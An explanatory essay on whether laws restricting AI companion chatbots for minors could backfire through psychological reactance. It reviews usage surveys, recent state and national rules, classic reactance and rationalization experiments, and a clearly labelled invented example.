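# Would restricting AI companions make them more appealing? The evidence on reactance

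## AI companions, the limits placed on them, and what it means to backfire

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Character.AI, where people talk with fictional characters, and Replika, which gives each user one artificial friend or partner. Some people instead confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which its maker sells mainly as a tool for getting things done. Lawmakers in several countries have begun to limit what these chatbots may do, mostly to protect children. A common objection is that forbidding a teenager a chatbot boyfriend will make her want it more. That may happen, but it is only one of several things people mean when they call a rule a failure, and a rule can fail by one measure and succeed by another.

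### How many people use them

The count depends on how "companion" is defined. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, defines a companion as a chatbot that its maker markets mainly as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance. Californian law defines it by capability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a companion chatbot gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with several exemptions. ChatGPT is plainly an assistant under the first definition but arguably a companion under the second. JCOTS, the commission that studies technology for Virginia's legislature, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that separating companions from chatbots that people merely use as companions makes no sense for policy, because the risks come from the same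 underlying technology and design.

The distinction between assistants and companions matters a lot, though, when counting users. Herbert and colleagues questioned 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and early March 2026, and found that 79% had at some time used an assistant or a companion. While 78% had used an assistant, 8% had used a product marketed as a companion, and only 4% had done so in the past four weeks. Quoting the 79% as the share of children who have used AI companions would therefore overstate it about tenfold.

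The 8% is also too small because it leaves out personal and social uses of assistants. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social, or about 39% of all the children in the survey. That category is broad and includes asking ChatGPT about a sore knee. But 28% of assistant users, or roughly 22% of all the children, reported specifically social uses, such as chatting about interests, role-play or flirting. Even that is more children than had ever opened a companion product.

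Children may also have under-reported their use of companions. Herbert and colleagues recruited them through their parents, from an online panel, and warn that some may have hidden it. Among parents whose child had used a companion, 43% knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant.

American figures vary more widely because the pollsters asked about different things. JCOTS cites two surveys by the Pew Research Center. In 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots, and 14% of all adults used them for companionship or emotional support. In 2025, 64% of teenagers used chatbots and 9% used Character.AI. Campaigners and newspapers most often quote a figure from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, which found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion. That is higher than Pew's figure for chatbots of every kind, so it is unlikely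 to cover only products like Character.AI. It may also include general-purpose chatbots. In a British survey that JCOTS also cites, 79% of the teenagers had used a "companion", and the one they preferred was ChatGPT.

RAND, a research organisation, reported in June 2026 that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Across the surveys, fewer than 10% of young people use products sold as companions, while roughly one in seven to one in five use any chatbot for emotional support. A rule that covers only companion products leaves most of their users with a substitute already on their phones.

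### Five kinds of limit

JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 American states during 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. These bills and other countries' measures contain five kinds of limits, listed here roughly from least to most restrictive: reminders and warnings, time limits, bans on particular features, age limits, and removal of the service for everyone. Most statutes combine two or three.

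**Reminders and warnings** leave the user free to carry on. California's 2025 law, *CA SB243*, requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to show a notice at least every three hours of continuing conversation. The notice must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The first part is a warning, because it advises against use, while the second is an information label, which only describes the product. People may well react differently to the two. JCOTS lists seven states that have modelled proposals on the Californian law. China's internet regulator proposed a shorter interval in its December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI services, with a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use.

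**Time limits** do take away access, at least for the rest of the day. California adopted them on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

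The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, which gives the sponsors' description before the signing, describes the time limit as a default setting that only a parent can change, along with silenced notifications and restrictions on what the chatbot remembers between conversations. Two fifteen-year-olds in the same class may therefore have different rules. The June 2026 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, starts the operators' duties on 1 July 2027 and deletes the existing duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder.

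**Feature bans** let young users keep the chatbot but remove the features that make it seem like a friend. New York has gone furthest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that an operator may not offer to under-18s. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of emotion. It also may not claim a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, offer personal opinions, or ask unprompted questions about feelings. Another item restricts memory, which is central to how companions work. The chatbot may not draw on personal matters that the user disclosed in an earlier session, or more than twelve hours ago.

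The New York law also applies well beyond products sold as companions. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026), an AFP report, lists ChatGPT among the chatbots covered. Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained that the law's vague language could deprive children of tutoring and homework help. California's SB 1119 is less strict about some of the same features. It makes operators liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends.

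To enforce its feature ban for minors, the New York law requires age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. Under the Senate's text, an operator may accept a user's stated age only if the user says they are under 18, so the law's practical effect on adults is an age check. The operator must also offer at least one method that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

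**Age limits** shut a group out of the service. On 15 June 2026 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a plan to restrict "romantic companion" chatbots to adults, alongside a ban on social media for under-16s. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, call the new minimum age a reasonable step but doubt that it targets the right problem. The 16- to 24-year-olds who worked with them as co-researchers thought AI romance potentially harmful but unlikely in their own lives, and worried more about relying on chatbots for emotional support and believing answers that merely sound expert. The paper also points out that a 17-year-old in Britain may legally have sex with another person but could not role-play romance with a chatbot. Neither objection predicts that the restriction would backfire by making these chatbots more appealing.

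Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes for AI services, in effect since 9 March 2026, aim to keep children away from pornography, high-impact violence and content that promotes self-harm or disordered eating. The codes are separate from the country's minimum age for social media accounts, and they still allow children to have chatbot friends. Companies set age limits too. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in 2025, and Replika and five other companions in the Australian survey were restricted to adults by their own terms of use. Before the codes began, 2% of the children surveyed had used a companion with an adults-only rating. Herbert and colleagues could not tell whether those children had bypassed an age check or never faced one.

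**Removal for everyone** is the rarest kind, and none of the American, British or Australian measures above does this. The best-known example is from February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing the data of Italian users, including adults. Removal needs no age check, but it also takes the companion away from people it was not meant to protect.

As of August 2026, Congress was considering bills of several of these kinds but had enacted none. The strictest, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for every companion account. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act is much less strict about chatbots. It would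 require them to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources, and remind minors to take a break after three hours. The House passed it 267 to 117 on 29 June, but EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) describes its path in the Senate as unclear.

A third bill, the CHATBOT Act, would establish parental controls and privacy protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced it on 5 August, according to Captain Compliance's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances KOSA and Children’s AI Safety Bills* (2026). An American teenager could therefore get anything from a pop-up every three hours to no companion.

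### Reactance, and four things that might rise

Reactance is the unpleasant drive to win back a freedom that a person feels has been threatened or removed. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966, and predictions that restrictions will backfire usually rely on it. On this account, a teenager who loses access to a chatbot because of a law resents the loss and wants the chatbot more. A restriction that makes something more attractive has a forbidden-fruit effect, while a rule or message that increases the behaviour it aims to reduce has a boomerang effect. Wanting something more does not necessarily mean using it more, though people easily assume it does.

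Restricting AI companions could affect four separate outcomes. The first is wanting, also called appeal, which is how much people say they like the companion or wish they could use it. Researchers measure this with questionnaires. The second is trying to get access, such as by entering a false birth date, borrowing a login or searching for a way around the block. The third is total use, meaning how many people talk to any chatbot as a companion, and for how long, across all services. The fourth is where that use takes place. If users leave a restricted app for another one and total use stays the same, that is displacement, and a count taken only on the restricted app will make the restriction look successful.

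Suppose a country passes a law barring under-18s from a companion app called Pip, with a face scan at sign-in. The numbers below are invented. They cover the same 1,000 fifteen-year-olds in the month before the law and in a later month, after it took effect.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Want to use Pip | 300 | 400 |
| Try to get onto Pip during the month | 220 | 140 |
| Use any chatbot as a companion each week | 200 | 110 |
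| Where they use it | 200 on Pip | 60 on Pip, 50 on a general assistant |

Desire for Pip has risen by a third. News of the ban reached children who had never heard of it, and some of them now think it must be worth having. Very few want it enough to talk an older brother into sitting in front of the camera for the scan. Of the 200 regular users, 60 got past the scan, 50 took their conversations to a general assistant, and 90 stopped. Getting past the scan took more effort than Pip was worth to most of the newly curious children and many of the regulars.

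Observers of this country can report different findings that are all true. A psychologist with a questionnaire finds a forbidden-fruit effect. A journalist finds 140 children trying to get around an age check that did not exist before the law. Pip's owners see their weekly teenage users fall by 70%, and a health ministry that counts companion use on every service sees a fall of 45%. With other numbers, the same law could have produced pure displacement, or a boomerang in which more than 200 children ended up with a companion. The example shows only that the first row of the table can rise while the third falls, so we cannot infer the third from evidence about the first.

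Before-and-after counts can also mislead when a product is spreading, because use can rise even when a ban is working. Herbert and colleagues think children's use of companions will probably grow as new ones appear. Suppose the number of weekly users would have risen from 200 to 260 without a ban, but rises only to 220 with one. A before-and-after count would show 20 more users, even though the ban kept 40 children from using companions.

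## The case that forbidding AI companions makes them more attractive

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance predicts that a law like the one against Pip, the fictional companion app, will make teenagers want the app more. Brehm tried to specify who would react, to which restrictions, and how strongly. By his conditions, restricting AI companions is more likely to backfire than restricting the phonograph records and laundry detergent that psychologists used in the first tests of the theory.

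### How reactance works

A fifteen-year-old who talks to a character on Pip most evenings might read in June that under-18s will lose the app in September. *Don't Tread on Me*, a review of reactance theory (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), divides the predicted response into four steps.

First, she has to believe that she is free to use Pip. *New Directions in Reactance Research* explains that Brehm meant specific freedoms, not a general sense of liberty. She must know that the option exists and feel able to take it, but she need not have used Pip yet or even want to very much.

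Then something threatens or eliminates the freedom. A threat, such as a warning or a parent's nagging, leaves the act possible but less comfortable. A ban that works eliminates the freedom. If she can get past the face scan with her brother's help, the ban has arguably only threatened her freedom.

She then feels reactance itself, which is mostly anger mixed with arguing back. Brehm thought nobody could measure it directly, so early experimenters inferred it from its supposed effects, usually a higher rating for whatever they had taken away. That is a weakness of the founding studies, since a higher rating can have other causes. Questionnaires that measure the feeling itself came only in the last twenty years or so.

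Last, she tries to get the freedom back. She can do this directly by using Pip anyway, perhaps more than before, which would be a boomerang effect. She can also get some of the freedom back indirectly, by watching or encouraging a friend who still has an account. Or she can direct her anger at the politicians who passed the law. Meanwhile, Pip will often become more attractive to her. Her behavior would fit the theory even if she only got angry at the politicians and never opened the app again. If every attempt fails, she may give up. Jack and Sharon Brehm, who restated the theory in 1981, expected people in that position to stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead.

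Brehm did not expect most attempts at influence to backfire outright. In *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) list reasons why backfiring is unusual: the message may be persuasive, the speaker may seem an expert, or people may not care much about the issue. They presumed that reactance often does more "to weaken positive influence" than to push people the other way. The theory would therefore ordinarily predict that a pop-up advising a teenager to take a break will work less well than its designers hope, not that it will keep her chatting.

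### Records, toys and detergent

*The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative* (Brehm, Stires and colleagues, 1966) is the first of the founding studies. Students rated several records, expecting to receive one as a gift. The experimenters let some of them believe they would choose the record themselves, and told others they would be given one. At a second session, students learned that the record they had ranked third was unavailable, and rated the records again. Those who had expected to choose now liked the missing record more, relative to those who had not. Scarcity alone cannot explain the difference, because the record was equally unavailable to both groups but only one had lost a choice.

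Michael Mazis, a marketing researcher who studied the theory outside the laboratory, objected that students who lost a record had not lost an important freedom, and that they might have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom* reports a later experiment that also used records, but with participants of the right age for a debate about teenagers. The experimenters offered 96 German pupils aged 15 to 17 a choice of four records as a present, then made two unavailable. As the paper's title indicates, reactance can outlast the restriction that caused it.

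In *Physical Barriers and Psychological Reactance* (1977), Sharon Brehm and Marsha Weinraub tested two-year-olds, who are less likely than adults to guess what a psychologist wants. They put two toys in a room, one in the open and one behind a transparent barrier. When the barrier was a foot high, boys could reach over it, and they went to either toy about equally quickly. When it was two feet high, they reached the toy behind it about three times as fast as the one in the open. This happened when the toys were different, which fits reactance theory, because a choice between identical toys matters little. But the girls did not respond to the high barrier as the boys did, which is a large exception for a study often cited as proof that it is human nature to want what we cannot have.

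To reduce water pollution, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates on 1 January 1972. For *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975), interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami seven to nine weeks after the ban began, along with 45 women in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. All were white, English-speaking, middle-income mothers who had mainly used phosphate detergents during the previous six months. They rated their usual phosphate brand on an 11-point scale for seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal.

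The Miami women gave higher ratings on all seven, averaging about 8.6 against 8.0 in Tampa. They were also less favourable towards the law and towards government action on water pollution, which looks like the hostility to the source that Brehm described. Some Miami residents smuggled detergent in from neighbouring counties or stockpiled it before the ban. Mazis made no prediction about the smugglers, since anyone willing to drive to another county for detergent may have been unusually fond of it before the ban. The same caution applies to newspaper interviews with teenagers who have dodged an age check.

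The difference between the cities is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had asked the women to rate their detergent before the ban, so the women in Miami may always have liked it more. Mazis also suggested that, after two months of using an inferior product, they may have preferred the old one by contrast rather than out of defiance.

He therefore put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly reformulated all its brands without phosphates, so its customers could keep buying the same brand. Other manufacturers took months, so their customers had to switch. The 44 switchers rated their new phosphate-free detergent at about 7.0 on average, while the 23 women who had kept their brand rated theirs at 7.9. The two groups rated the banned phosphate detergent almost identically. Mazis suggested that the old detergents already scored so high that they had little room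 to rise, but the best-known field study of reactance still found stronger evidence that people disliked the replacement than that they wanted the banned product more.

Mazis's result suggests that banning a companion would annoy teenagers more than banning some of its features. A teenager whose chatbot loses its flattery and long memory under New York's law keeps the same app under the same name, like the women who kept their brand. One who loses Pip altogether and has to use a homework assistant instead is like the women who had to switch, and she would probably direct much of her annoyance at the homework assistant.

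### Scarcity as a second reason

Timothy Brock, another American psychologist, proposed in 1968 that the harder a commodity is to get, the more people value it, even when nobody has lost a choice. His commodity theory covers anything useful that a person can possess and pass on to someone else, including information and experiences. Scarcity can come from a small supply, a high price, a long wait, or a rule about who may have the commodity.

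Robert Cialdini argues in *Influence*, a popular book on persuasion, that people use availability as a quick guide to quality because things that are hard to get are usually better than things that are easy to get. A twelve-year-old who learns that a chatbot is for adults only may therefore conclude that it is more exciting than the ones she has tried.

AI companions don't quite fit Brock's definition. Software never runs out, and a user can't give a friend the rapport she has built with a chatbot over six months. But she can give the friend her login, and an age limit can make logins scarce in a school where any student could have had one the year before.

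Cialdini also gives an example from his own life of how easily this kind of desire can fade. He lived near a large Mormon temple and had never cared to go inside. Then he read that its inner rooms, normally closed to outsiders, would be open for a few days after a renovation, and he immediately decided to take the tour. When he phoned a friend to invite him along, the friend asked why he was so keen. Cialdini realised that the only attraction was that he would soon be unable to go, and he changed his mind.

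### Why companions look like a strong case

Brehm held that people react more strongly when the freedom matters to them. A teenager who tells a chatbot things she tells nobody else has much more to lose than students denied their third-favourite record. Brehm also thought the reaction would be stronger when nothing else met the same need. Taking away a food, for example, provokes a hungry person more if the cupboard is otherwise empty. A user attached to one particular character is in that position. This is probably the best argument that companions differ from other products, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tested the idea. Most young people who confide in chatbots also have more alternatives than such a user, because they can use general assistants.

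Attachment also complicates the evidence. If a companion's maker went bankrupt, a user would want the companion back out of grief or habit, even though nobody had forbidden it. A ban would cause the same loss, so only the additional desire it creates counts as evidence for reactance.

The argument feels most natural for romance. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) give the example of a man who becomes more attracted to the person he loves because his mother advises him against them. They suggest that Romeo and Juliet might soon have tired of each other if their families had left them alone, an idea that psychologists have also tested on real couples. Britain's plan singles out romantic companions, which, if Schumpe and Leander are right, are the type of chatbot most likely to become more attractive when forbidden.

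Adolescents are also taking over decisions from their parents. *How is parental psychological control associated with adolescent mental health* cites studies in which teenagers with less autonomy at home showed stronger reactance. These are correlations, and a defiant teenager may provoke her parents into stricter control. Still, they suggest that California's parent-controlled time limit would provoke the most resentment in controlling households, where parents are presumably least likely to lift it.

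Most companion use is private, which could make a ban add to the appeal in some ways and reduce it in others. A private conversation does no obvious harm to anyone else, so a teenager may see less reason for the state to interfere. Evasion is also easy to hide from parents. But part of the pleasure of breaking a rule is being seen to break it, and a secret relationship with a chatbot probably can't impress people the way smoking a forbidden cigarette can.

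The wording and extent of a rule should also matter. In a pilot experiment reported in *Taming the white bear*, researchers gave candy to 181 undergraduates. Students told not to eat it rated their sense of restriction at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, against 5.8 for those given no instruction, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Students ordered to eat the candy did not feel less free to eat other things. Forbidding something may therefore bother people more than commanding it. But these ratings measured how restricted the students felt, which in Brehm's sequence comes well before wanting the candy more.

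Brehm and Brehm expected more reactance when a rule threatened a larger share of a person's freedoms. A British fifteen-year-old would lose romantic chatbots and social media under the same plan, and New York's list of twelve prohibited features is long enough to feel like a large loss of freedom. However, the evidence for this effect is little more than one early study that supported it and another that did not. Siegel and Rosenberg have more recently proposed a "reactive spiral", in which anger left over from one restriction makes people more sensitive to the next. If they are right, a government that bans social media and chatbots a few months apart risks a stronger reaction to the second ban.

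A weak justification should strengthen reactance. The British plan is vulnerable here because 17-year-olds will notice that the age of consent is lower than the age for a romantic chatbot. The reaction also depends on what the restriction means for someone's future, according to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*. A 17-year-old would have to wait only months, while a twelve-year-old would have to wait six years, half as long as they have been alive.

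The size of the obstacle also matters. Schumpe and Leander draw on Brehm's later work on motivation, which implies that reactance is weakest when a barrier is trivial or makes the behaviour impossible, and stronger in between. A box asking for a date of birth is too easy to get past to cause lasting resentment, and a check that nobody can beat gives teenagers no reason to keep trying. Many age checks fall between these extremes. On this account, a face scan that an older brother can pass is close to the worst design, because it annoys a teenager but still lets her get access with his help.

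Forbidding AI companions may not make them more attractive to the users who most worry lawmakers. *Don't Tread on Me* reports a 2021 study in which Rosenberg and Siegel found that people reacted most strongly to a controlling message when they had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, a controlling message provoked no more reactance than a supportive one. If the heaviest users of companions are lonely and anxious teenagers, they may be less inclined to rebel than their more confident classmates.

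### Who makes this argument

Schumpe and Leander state the general case about as strongly as anyone, and they explain it by what they call counterfinality. In their account, people judge an activity partly by how well it seems to serve a goal, and an activity that harms another goal seems to serve the first one better. Drugs at a party, for example, look more enjoyable to a teenager because taking them breaks her parents' rules. Schumpe and Leander think it might be worthwhile in some cases to "consider revoking the prohibition". As an alternative, they recommend offering people another way to get what they were after. Mazis's switchers give reason for caution about this alternative, because people may dislike a substitute that is forced on them.

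The direct evidence for counterfinality comes from studies of tattoos and mouthwash. Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfinality*, asked 96 people with tattoos how much the tattooing had hurt and how well it had achieved its purpose, such as looking unique or annoying their parents. The more it had hurt, the better they thought it had worked, with a correlation of 0.42. In a second study, 49 students read about a mouthwash whose label either promised no burn or read "It burns – but it kills the germs". The burning version seemed more unpleasant, and students who expected more unpleasantness also expected the mouthwash to work better. People may just have learned that strong medicine stings, and tattoos and mouthwash are very different from chatbots. But if the mechanism is real, warning people that AI companions are bad for their friendships could make them expect the companions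 to be better company.

Critics who warn that technology bans could backfire are often worried about harms other than increased appeal. Spichak (2026) interviewed three of them for *How Social Media and Chatbot Bans Could Backfire*. Amanda Third, who co-directs a research centre on young people at Western Sydney University and sits on advisory boards for Google and Snapchat, objects that Australia's social media ban "potentially makes children more unsafe and protects very few". She expects much the same from limits on chatbots, though there were no data on those yet. David Greene, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries about young people being cut off from their communities and about the data that age checks collect. Michael Geist, a law professor in Ottawa, thinks some of Canada's proposed chatbot rules are reasonable but the bill is badly underspecified.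 Spichak quotes none of them predicting that teenagers will want chatbots more. Third's argument is that bans push young people to less safe services, and it would hold even if the ban didn't change how much teenagers wanted what was banned.

*A Psychological Reactance Perspective of Social Media Prohibition and Outcomes* (2025) applies reactance theory to the debate about teenagers and social media. It sets out to compare young adults who had used social media in adolescence with those who had not. The full argument about AI companions still has to be built from general theory and research on other products, so its strength depends on how closely those products resemble companions.

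### What the view predicts

Most children have never used an AI companion, so the argument depends heavily on how a ban would affect those children. If a ban led one in twenty of the Australian children who had never tried a companion to start, they would outnumber the 4% who had used one in the past four weeks. Reactance theory and commodity theory differ on whether this is likely.

| Person | Reactance theory | Commodity theory |
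|---|---|---|
| Already uses Pip | Wants it more, especially if attached to it | Wants it more |
| Has never used Pip but knew that she could | Wants it somewhat more, if the option mattered to her | Wants it more, if she sees any use in it |
| First hears of Pip from news of the ban | Little change, because she did not know she had this freedom | Wants it more, if she sees any use in it |
| Grows up with the age limit already in place | Little change, because she never felt free to use it | Wants it more for as long as it stays hard to get |

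The curiosity of the children in the Pip example is therefore hard to explain by reactance. They cannot have been defending a freedom they didn't know they had. They may have been indignant on behalf of friends, since people do react to seeing others restricted. Scarcity explains their curiosity better, and publicity may explain it better still. Thousands of children learn that a chatbot exists when the news reports that it is dangerous, and some would try it after any report about it, even one that didn't mention danger.

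Reactance and scarcity should also differ in timing. Reactance should be strongest as people are about to lose the freedom. Schumpe and Leander cite research in which people reacted more strongly just before a restriction than after it took effect. In New York, reactance should therefore peak in the weeks between the governor signing the law and the law taking effect. If companions become more appealing because they are scarce, that appeal should last as long as the restriction does.

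Advocates of the backfire view should disagree about which teenagers will react most. On one account, it should be those with high trait reactance, a lasting tendency to resist rules and advice. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a study in which a message about compulsory COVID-19 vaccination aroused more reactance than one about voluntary vaccination, but only among people high in this trait. Schumpe and colleagues, however, expect counterfinality to be strongest in people who care about both of the conflicting goals. By that logic, a ban would add the most to a chatbot's appeal for teenagers who hate to break rules, and very little for those who never cared about them. The teenagers who hate to break rules are also the least likely to evade an age check by asking a sibling to sit for the face scan.

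## The case that limits reduce use, and the case that they only move it

People who want to keep children off AI companions rarely discuss whether a ban would make the chatbots more tempting. They expect a ban to make the chatbots harder to get, and they think this matters more. Many of their opponents also pay little attention to temptation. They think a teenager who wants someone to talk to will find another chatbot, however she feels about the one she lost.

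### How a limit could reduce use while desire stays the same

The simplest way limits could reduce use is by making companions harder to get, since a bored thirteen-year-old can't download an app that is no longer in the app store. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, uses this point to answer the objection that companies will operate from abroad. Apple and Google distribute the vast majority of apps to American users, so she would require them to remove companions that break the rules, wherever the maker is based. Pressure on payment processors could also help, as it has against online gambling. Bernstein, a law professor, accepts that neither method is flawless, and she aims to change the incentives of most companies rather than achieve perfect compliance.

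The effort of getting around a limit also matters, as in the Pip example, and it probably deters casual users most. The 60 children who got past Pip's face scan may therefore include many of the children lawmakers were most worried about, so the law could have done less good than a fall in the number of users suggests.

Who has to make the effort also matters. Bernstein wants minors excluded by default, so that companies must check users' ages before giving them access. She distrusts rules that let parents consent to their children's use, because children routinely get around parental controls and companies have little incentive to enforce them.

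A fall in use can also spread from friend to friend. Suppose 90 of Pip's users stop because of the law, and every ten who stop lead two of their friends to stop as well. Those 18 friends then lead three or four more to stop, and the total eventually reaches about 112. Friends do tell each other which companion apps to try, but this effect is probably smaller than for social media, because a chatbot, unlike Instagram, works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it.

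A law can also signal disapproval. *Banning Smoking in Parks and on Beaches* describes outdoor smoking bans as attempts to "denormalize" smoking and ultimately change public norms and behaviour. Such a law may have some effect even if nobody enforces it. *Aspirational Laws in Action*, Depoorter and Tontrup's randomized field experiment on an unenforced smoking ban, found that the ban could make people more sensitive to violations of their rights, whatever they thought of the law. Bystanders can object to a smoker, but nobody sees a girl typing to a companion in bed, so disapproval would have to reach her through her parents and friends.

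### Coming to accept a settled rule

None of these mechanisms requires anyone to want a companion less, but rationalization does. Once a restriction seems settled, people who rationalize it come to accept it and value the lost option less. This is the opposite of reactance, and psychologists had evidence for both.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people's response to a restriction depends on whether they think they can still escape it. Kristin Laurin reasons in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that people are better off giving up when they can't do anything about a restriction, but that when they have a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more gives them a reason to fight.

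In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, and that they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those who thought it was only likely were less favourable, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often. Those who rarely drove showed neither reactance nor rationalization, which suggests that a ban on companions would do little to change how children who have never used one feel about them.

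The second experiment tested whether the prospect of a ban on using a phone while driving changed how much people valued doing so. The 258 participants, all living in the United States, read that a ban was certain, very likely or somewhat likely, or read nothing about a ban. For half of them the information concerned the United States, and for the other half India. Participants who read that a ban in the United States was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, while those who read that it was very likely or somewhat likely said it mattered more. Bans in India had no effect. This helps to rule out the explanation that people think better of a law when nobody seems to oppose it, because that should have affected opinions whichever country the law was in.

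Each of the eight groups had only about 32 people, and the paper makes some of the results look stronger than they are. It tests differences between two groups as if it were comparing four, which makes the p-values too small. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the ban had no effect. Researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) Recalculated in the usual way, the p-values for the differences between the American and Indian versions remain below 0.05. But among people who read about the United States, the p-value for the difference between a ban that is certain and no ban rises from 0.02 to about 0.06. The paper is decent evidence that certainty matters, and weaker evidence that a ban that is certain makes people value something less than they would with no ban. Neither experiment measured whether anyone drove more slowly or put their phone away.

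Laurin and colleagues call a restriction absolute if it is complete, certain and permanent. It is not absolute if it exempts some people, still needs approval, is hard to enforce, or might be repealed under pressure from opponents. By this definition, almost no limit on AI companions is absolute. Age limits exempt adults and expire on a user's eighteenth birthday. A parent can change California's time limit, and the GUARD Act still needed a Senate vote in the summer of 2026. New York's law is more certain now that the governor has signed it, but teenagers may find its age checks easy to get around.

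That would seem to favour reactance, but the experiments varied only the chance that a law would pass. No participant faced a rule that was certain to pass and easy to evade, as many teenagers will. Laurin and colleagues also suspect that people's perceptions of a rule matter more than its details. A twelve-year-old might experience a six-year wait as permanent. The researchers add that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. Losing a companion overnight is much less extreme, but it could seem too sudden to rationalize for someone who talks to it every day.

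Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the idea that people accept a rule once it takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports that San Franciscans rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days just after it began than in the days just before, and that Ontarians did the same with a targeted smoking ban. This matches the research that Schumpe and Leander cite on the timing of reactance.

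Another test failed to find the expected resistance. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues (2019) told 109 students in Salzburg about a scheme to make their university greener. The students read that taking part would be compulsory, compulsory for a six-month trial, or voluntary. Neither kind of compulsion produced significantly more reactance than the invitation to volunteer, even though the trial should have provoked it because the rule was not yet settled. But the scheme gave students a chore, picking up litter, rather than taking away something they enjoyed. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues also cite a Swiss study in which smoking bans gained acceptance over time in areas with strict rules and were less popular in areas with laxer ones.

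### The forbidden toy

A much older experiment suggests a gentle prohibition can reduce appeal more than a harsh one. Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, asked 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, most of them four years old, to rank five toys. The experimenter put each child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child received both versions, about 45 days apart. None played with the forbidden toy, and afterwards they ranked all five again.

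Several weeks later, the experimenter ran half the children through a third version, in which he made no threat and took the toy with him when he left.

| What the experimenter did | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Took the toy away, no threat | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith attributed the difference to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A child who faced only the experimenter's annoyance had a much weaker reason to leave the toy alone than one who faced a severe threat, and could explain his obedience to himself by deciding that the toy wasn't so good after all.

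Both sides can use the result in the third row. Taking the toy away raised its appeal about as often as a severe threat did, so the severity of the threat probably added nothing. Aronson and Carlsmith suggested that the toy became more appealing because the experimenter had drawn attention to it, or because the children had tired of the other four. Brehm, whose theory of reactance appeared three years later, could have attributed the same rise to reactance. The increase after a severe threat also seemed to fade. When the children came back 45 days later, three of the 11 who had first received the severe threat ranked the toy higher than they originally had, and five of the 11 who had first received the mild threat still ranked it lower. The groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference.

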